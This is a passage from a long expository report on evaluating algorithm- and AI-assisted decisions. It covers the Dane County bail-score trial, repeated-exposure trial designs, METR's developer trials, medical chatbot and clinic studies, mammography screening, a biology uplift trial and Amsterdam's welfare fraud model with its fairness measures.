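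The published abstract says that replacing the judge with the score gives worse performance. That is true of false positives, but the overall comparison depends on ℓ, the weight of a false positive (an unnecessary cash bail) relative to a false negative. For new arrests, the judge was clearly better only if ℓ was at least 1.78, and the result was ambiguous with equal weights. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. No value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100 clearly favoured the score.

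Researchers can use the same data to test an algorithm that did not exist during the trial, as long as they can calculate its recommendation for each recorded case. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, an open-source language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's inputs for each person and asked for a decision. Its decisions, too, would have imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's in every subgroup they examined.

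Llama 3 is now an old model, and Ben-Michael and colleagues report results for only one prompt. The model also had less information than the judge, who had read the affidavit and listened to two lawyers. The result is a reason not to use that model with that prompt for bail decisions, but it is weak evidence about newer models.

They also looked for cases where the score might be worth showing. The best rule they found was to show it only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This would have cut the error rate by just 1 percentage point.

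### One commissioner, and other limits

The trial had thousands of cases but very few decision-makers. According to Greiner and colleagues, one commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. The results are good evidence about how he used the PSA, but another commissioner might trust or need it more, and adding cases from the same courtroom would not show whether that is true.

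Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed that it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked in December 2019 what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on outcomes, he replied, "I'd be astonished." The county would have reached a different conclusion from the trial's if it had relied on his opinion.

He also thought he had become better at guessing the scores in cases where he didn't have them. If he was right, the PSA was influencing some decisions in the comparison group, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

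The three-way comparison assumes that the score affects later outcomes only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the commissioner usually mentioned the score aloud in front of the arrested person, who might have taken it as a warning. More importantly, the office that supervised people after release normally used the recommended supervision level in cases with the score and its own judgement in the others. Two people with the same bond could therefore receive different supervision because of the PSA. The comparison of outcomes by Danser and colleagues does not need this assumption, because it measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including these other routes.

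The definition of an error is also debatable. Wisconsin law limits the amount of bail to what is necessary to make someone return to court, and in practice the commissioner concentrated on the next court date. The published paper evaluates his decisions mainly by new arrests, though the earlier version finds no significant improvement for missed court dates either. Cash bail also counts as correct whenever the person would have had a new arrest after a signature bond, even if the bail did not prevent one. If only about 5% of people respond to bail, most of these "correct" decisions did not prevent an arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what would happen after a signature bond, because also considering what would happen after cash bail would require stronger assumptions.

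Random assignment kept the county's other reforms from distorting the trial's comparison. In May 2018, for instance, the county began sending mandatory text-message reminders to everyone in its monitoring programme. If a study had compared court attendance before and after the PSA was introduced, the effect of the reminders might have looked like an effect of the PSA. In the trial, people in both groups could receive the reminders.

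### When people change with use

Hanson's improved guessing is one way a decision-maker can adapt to an algorithm. Automation bias may also grow with use. Alert fatigue, the opposite problem, may grow too: people who have seen too many false alarms start to ignore useful warnings. People may also learn when to trust a system and when to overrule it, which would make it more valuable over time.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how behaviour changes under repeated exposure to the algorithm.

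They propose measuring four effects. Let Y(history, now) be the average outcome at time t, where higher values are better. "History" is 1 if the decision-maker had the algorithm for all earlier decisions and 0 if they had it for none, and "now" is 1 if they have it at time t and 0 if they don't.

- Global effect: τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). This compares constant use with no use.
- Immediate effect: δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). This is the effect of getting the algorithm for the first time.
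- Habituation effect: Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). This compares an experienced user with a first-time user.
- Skilling effect: λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). This compares someone who has just lost the algorithm with someone who never had it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. For example, suppose that a hospital measures how many diagnoses its doctors get right in week 20:

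| Group of doctors | Weeks 1–19 | Week 20 | Correct in week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | Off | Off | 70% |
| Newly assisted | Off | On | 78% |
| Always assisted | On | On | 73% |
| Assistance withdrawn | On | Off | 66% |

The immediate effect is +8 percentage points, the habituation effect is −5 and the global effect is +3. The algorithm still helps, but most of its initial benefit is gone. The skilling effect is −4, meaning that doctors who lose the algorithm now do worse than if they had never used it. Some medical researchers worry about this loss of skill.

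Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the decision-makers, because these numbers would not show why the benefit shrank. Automation bias and alert fatigue could both produce a negative habituation effect, but they need different remedies.

A trial that switches the algorithm on and off from case to case, as Dane County's did, would give a misleading result in this hospital. Every doctor would have used the algorithm for about half of their earlier cases. If half the exposure produces half the change, they would get 75.5% of cases right with the algorithm and 68% without it. The trial would report a benefit of 7.5 points, when the true effect of constant use is 3 points. The estimate would be too high because the trial would measure the doctors' work with the algorithm before they had fully adapted to it, and compare that with their unaided work after their skills had already declined.

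Wang and Baiocchi show with a simple model how the same design can underestimate automation bias. In the model, the chance that someone agrees with the algorithm when they see it is

q + b + cS

where q is how often they would agree without seeing it, b is the immediate effect of seeing it, and S is a weighted average of past exposure, from 0 to 1. A positive c means that exposure makes people more likely to agree. Let b be 5 percentage points and c be 20. After a long trial with the algorithm on for half of the cases, S averages 0.5 and agreement rises by 15 points. With constant use, S approaches 1 and the rise is 25 points.

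Hanson's guessing would also lead a trial to underestimate the algorithm's effect. If exposure to the PSA taught him something he could apply without it, this positive skilling effect would make the gap between his two sets of cases too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyze only first arrests, which makes it more plausible that one case does not influence another. This removes repeated appearances by the same arrested person, but Hanson had still seen many scores. An earlier analysis of the trial found no influence between successive cases, though Wang and Baiocchi note that the researchers acknowledged their test may have lacked the power to detect it.

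### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning decision-makers, rather than cases, to a schedule. Some always have the algorithm, some never do, and the rest either gain it or lose it at a randomly assigned time. A standard "stepped wedge" trial has only staggered starts, so adding staggered stops makes this a "stepped double wedge". At each point after the first, the trial contains all four groups from the hospital table, and an analyst can compare their average outcomes.

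The main disadvantage is that this design requires many decision-makers. A trial with T time periods has 2T schedules: always, never, T − 1 starting times and T − 1 stopping times. Even with one person on each schedule, 20 weekly periods would require 40 decision-makers, and averages based on one person would be very noisy. Dane County, where one commissioner heard most cases, could not have run such a trial.

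An organisation that only wants the global effect should use a simpler design, where each decision-maker has the algorithm in every case or in none. Randomising case by case gives more precise estimates, but of the wrong quantity if decision-makers adapt their behaviour. Case-by-case randomisation seems most reasonable for a short trial, or where a pilot has found little adaptation.

### When the system changes, or nobody will work without it

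Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. This assumption fits the PSA, a fixed formula, better than a commercial language model, which its developer may update at any time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, checking whether participants follow their assigned condition, and recording the prompts and settings. For new causal claims, it also proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The 5.6-point rise in agreement in Dane County, with a standard error of 2.0, is almost exactly at that stricter threshold.

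Keeping the same version of a tool throughout a trial makes the results easier to interpret, but they can become out of date. Dane County stopped randomising at the end of 2019 and got the final report in January 2024. A language model could go through several generations in that time, and a hospital or court would have to decide whether findings about the old version still applied.

Another threat is that the comparison group disappears. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in its research on software developers. Its first trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% *longer* on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second trial with newer tools. Developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

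The second trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial, METR estimates that AI reduced task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

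Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving will be 10%, even if the trial is perfectly run. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit for this reason, though it describes the data as only very weak evidence of the benefit's size.

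All the possible remedies have drawbacks. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks that participants don't choose. Fixed tasks prevent people from holding work back but may not resemble what they normally do. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

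Dane County largely avoided this problem because the case number determined whether the commissioner got the score, and he could not hold back hearings he would rather not conduct without it. Other institutions can do the same where they control the flow of cases, most easily when they first introduce a system. Once staff have reorganised their work around the system, removing it from half of the cases is itself disruptive, and the comparison no longer shows how the institution worked before the system arrived.

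## Medical chatbots: from exam scores to patients and clinics

Medical researchers have compared people alone, a machine alone and the two together, much as in Dane County. Some studied members of the public, and others studied clinicians at work.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Large language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and about one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (February 2026), reports a test of whether the models' knowledge helps these people. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to its design before they collected the data.

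Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each one, they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343), Command R+ (314) or whatever they would normally use at home (301). Most people in this last group, the control, relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant judged one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

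| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

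The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If the people with a model named one a third of the time, the control group did so about 47% of the time.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. Choosing the right action matters more for safety than identifying the condition, because someone who calls an ambulance without knowing what is wrong still gets help. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is nearly 6 percentage points either way, so a model could still have made people's choices somewhat better or worse.

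Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out part of the scenario, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

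More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but participants named one in only about half that share of final answers. A model typically suggested about two conditions, of which 34% were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 39% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant said they followed the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

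A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily fix either problem. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues think a chatbot for the public will need similar interviewing skills.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it more fully, or more frantically, than a volunteer who has read about one. The three models are also old now. In June 2026, Dennstädt reported in *Medicine* on a comparison in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat specialised clinical AI systems on medical tests. That is progress on the part of the task that the older models could already do. Another study with people is needed to find out whether they now get more out of a conversation with a model.

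### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted their results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. For all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition with its help. In several cases, the model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of participants named a relevant condition.

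The models' exam scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on that topic. A correlation could have made the exam useful even if it overstated every model's performance.

A simulated user is a more realistic substitute. The researchers had one language model play the patient and consult another model about the scenario. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the best action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the rates for real participants.

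Simulated accuracy was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. If real people's accuracy rose by 10 points whenever simulated accuracy rose by 10, the slope of a line through the results would be 1. For choosing an action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For naming conditions, they were all zero or slightly negative. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios, but they are much nearer to 0 than to 1.

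The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people differ in what they leave out, what they ask and whether they believe the answer.

This was a rather simple way to build a simulated patient. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend simulators that account for the user's situation as a practical aid to evaluation. A simulator based on transcripts of real conversations, including the things people leave out, might do better than the simple one. But its developer would have to show that it predicts what people do, as would anyone who simulates a whole society.

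### AI Consult in a working clinic

Clinicians may be better than the public at using a model's advice. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' work during a visit. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, and diagnoses and treats a wide range of conditions.

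*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool developed. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background. When the clinician finishes a section of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. A red alert pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it but doesn't have to act on it.

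Small timing choices mattered a lot. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. After the launch, observers in the clinics noticed that feedback arrived too late because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Testing before the launch had not revealed this. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

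From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The comparison covered 39,579 visits, with 57 clinicians using the tool and 49 working without it. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals for diagnosis and treatment.

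| Type of error | First month | From 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about 5.5 diagnostic errors and 7 treatment errors per 100 visits in the later period. These numbers imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Care at the clinics was often poor, the raters' standard was demanding, or both.

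In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, judged most of them good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Colleagues in each clinic promoted the tool, managers coached individual clinicians, and Penda told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked among their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

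The campaign probably helped, but nobody randomised it. During the first month, Penda was also making the software faster and adjusting its thresholds, and clinicians were getting used to using it. The study therefore can't show how much of the later improvement came from management's campaign.

A more serious problem is that the raters judged the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, around 600 characters by the end versus 490 in the other group. A clinician can sometimes clear an alert by writing more, so some of the improvement may be better documentation of the same care. This would fit the large drop in history and examination errors, though it would not obviously explain why the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

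The raters often disagreed, too. When two of them judged the same visit, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors. Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it is not a reason to think the benefit was illusory.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. OpenAI presents the partnership as research on the "model-implementation gap", the difference between what models can do and how people use them. Both organisations had an interest in a favourable result, although random assignment and blinded rating left them less room to influence it.

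### From fewer errors to better health

Korom and colleagues also looked at how patients fared. In a phone call eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

Patients' opinions can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek more care elsewhere (8%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12%). Korom and colleagues suggest that the patients given inappropriate medication felt they had got what they needed, whether or not they had.

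Two patients died in cases that Penda reviewed, one in the group with the tool and one in the group without it. The software produced red alerts for both, but nobody could see them in the group without the tool. The patient in the other group was an infant with low oxygen levels. The alerts recommended giving oxygen, so a test of the model's output would have counted this case as a success. However, red alerts did not yet appear reliably, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

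The same network soon held a trial to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

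The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect of between 13 fewer and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients.

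Experts again gave higher marks to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. So the trial partly confirms the earlier study, but it doesn't show that the tool made patients healthier.

The earlier figures help explain why. If 57% of visits involve a treatment error and 2% end in treatment failure, at most about 1 error in 28 leads to a failure. Preventing 7 errors per 100 visits would therefore prevent only 2 or 3 failures per 1,000 patients, unless the errors the tool prevents are unusually dangerous. A trial with fewer than 10,000 patients can't reliably detect such a small difference. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest effects on rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

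The average can also hide large benefits to a few people. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with leading her to a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. If she had, the missed defect might not have shown up as a treatment failure within two weeks.

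Clinicians also often failed to follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%.

The first study evaluated AI Consult together with a campaign, while the second evaluated it under more ordinary conditions, with no extra incentives for clinicians to use it, so their results need not match. The second trial also began four days after the first study ended, in mostly the same clinics. Some clinicians in its control group may have already learned from the tool, or from colleagues who had it. In the first study, one clinician had noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Either influence would make the measured benefit too small.

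### Doctors without the AI they are used to

Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), one of the studies they cite, Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

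Doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI after it was introduced. In the three months before its introduction, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the drop, this would be a negative skilling effect, like the one in the hypothetical hospital whose doctors lost their algorithm.

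But this observational study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never had the AI, so something else may have changed between the periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

One of the study's results supports this objection. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or part of the decline had another cause. Each of the 19 doctors had also done over 2,000 colonoscopies, so a large loss of skill within three months would be surprising. It seems about as plausible that they paid less attention when the AI was off, and managers would need a different remedy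 for that.

The study is a good reason to run a trial, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose. The stepped double wedge design would suit such a trial because it compares doctors who have just lost access to an algorithm with doctors who never had it.

### Trials that found a benefit

Some tools have helped in ordinary use, though often by less than their makers claimed. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft had advertised that its product saved five minutes per patient. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, that product had no statistically significant effect on the time doctors spent on notes, while a competitor reduced it by 9.5%. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third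 of visits. In another study, 86.5% of doctors thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions did not match the measured changes.

The evidence is much better for breast screening. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

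Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. False alarms were about equally common (1.5% and 1.4%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. MASAI therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

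This difference isn't statistically significant either, but it supports a stronger conclusion than the similar-looking result in Kenya. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without missing many more cancers, though it does not yet show that fewer women die.

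AI was also easier to build into MASAI's task. The software gets the whole image, so it doesn't depend on what a patient thinks to mention, and its score determines how many radiologists read the image. For the Nairobi tool to help, a busy clinician had to write down the right facts, read the alert and then change the patient's care.

### Novices in a laboratory

In these medical examples, good test scores overstated how much people benefited, and test scores can also overstate how much harm people can cause. Language models do well on biology benchmarks, which has led to concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work.

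Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that evaluators should measure this help directly. They call it harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Their main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

If 10% of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 30% complete it with those tools plus AI, U is 3. The comparison group should have a search engine and other normal resources, because a comparison with people who have nothing would exaggerate the uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the person contributes anything. As in NIST's pilot, the tasks have to be harmless proxies.

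*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant.

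These percentages are 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. Their ratio is about 0.8, but with so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The models could therefore have made completion much less likely or nearly three times as likely.

The other results weakly suggest a small benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A pooled analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

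For a safety decision, "no significant difference" is a weak result. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that missing a real danger is worse in this setting than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a U of 5. To claim that a model is safe, a researcher should show that the effect lies within limits set in advance, much as the MASAI trial did for interval cancers. The novice trial makes a fivefold increase in completion look unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling.

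The trial also tested models from mid-2025 with untrained people, so it can't show how much newer models would help them, or how much any model would help someone with experience. Repeating such a trial for every new model would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to forecast uplift, with human trials as spot checks. That would require many more trials to establish how scores and uplift are related. It would also work only if the two are related, and in Bean and colleagues' study, exam scores predicted very little about how well people would do with a model's help.

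## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: corrected in testing, biased again in use

Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model on past applications, found that it was biased and corrected it. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applicants, and it was biased again, largely in the opposite direction. While the medical trials compared care with and without a tool over the same period, Amsterdam took one model through several stages, each closer to ordinary use.

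Earlier Dutch systems had done serious damage. The national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents on childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, were falsely accused of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In Rotterdam, journalists at Lighthouse Reports found that a risk score for welfare recipients was biased against women, parents and non-native speakers of Dutch, among others. Rotterdam had never run code to check for such bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

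Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, selected benefit applications for further investigation, a job caseworkers were already doing. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. They can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and applicants may be paid late in the meantime. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

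*Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps that people carried out after the model flagged a welfare application. One enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone from a different department made the decision.

### From old case files to a first test

Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as worth investigating or not. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to investigators.

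At this stage, the developers could check how well the model reproduced old judgements, but not whether those judgements were right. They also had no labels for people nobody had investigated, which is another case of selective labels.

In the next stage, a "pre-pilot", the city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was much like a silent deployment, but on past cases. It could reveal wrongful flags among fairly recent applicants, but not how staff would respond to a flag on a live case.

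The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which developers rarely do. They had shown the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

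### Four ways to measure fairness

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. The table gives the first model's results per 1,000 applicants in each group, calculated from the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
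| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

Four common measures use these same counts but divide different numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flagged ÷ everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
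| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |

A model meets each standard if the percentage is the same for both groups. Amsterdam's model had a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, who were 70% more likely than Dutch applicants to be flagged when they had done nothing wrong. But its false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

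The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning the proportion of applications that are worth investigating. In these data, the base rate was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, leaving 40% and 53% blameless. The last two measures are related as follows:

false positive share = false positive rate × blameless proportion of the group

If the city reduces the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the non-Dutch false positive rate is 13.70% ÷ 40.3%, or 34%, still well above the Dutch rate of 25.86%. If the city instead equalises the false positive rates at 25.86%, the non-Dutch false positive share drops to 10.4%, and Dutch applicants are then more likely to be wrongly flagged. Both measures can be equal across the two groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never wrongly flags anyone.

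Removing 40 wrongful flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with no other change, would equalise the false positive shares but widen the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. That rate would fall to 28% for non-Dutch people and stay at 40% for Dutch people, so the gap would grow from 6 percentage points to 12.

A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. A perfect model would wrongly flag no one, though it would still flag 60% of one group and 47% of the other.

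Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It regarded the false discovery rate as more a measure of efficiency than of harm to vulnerable people. The city's guide for developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), supports focusing on wrongful flags when an intervention is punitive. For an assistive intervention, such as a subsidy, it advises looking at the people the model wrongly passes over.

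The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an evaluator needs only the number of wrongful flags and the size of each group. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants were blameless. But even when the shares are equal, blameless people in one group can be more likely to be flagged, as the 34% and 26% show. Someone who has filled in the form correctly may care more about that risk than about their group's false positive share.

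### The correction and the live pilot

To correct the model, the city made some past cases in the training data count more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the other two groups. This weakened the statistical link between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating. It also weakened the link between being worth investigating and any facts the model was allowed to use that correlated with nationality.

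After the correction, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. These tests could show that the correction worked on the city's existing records, but not that it would work on new applicants.

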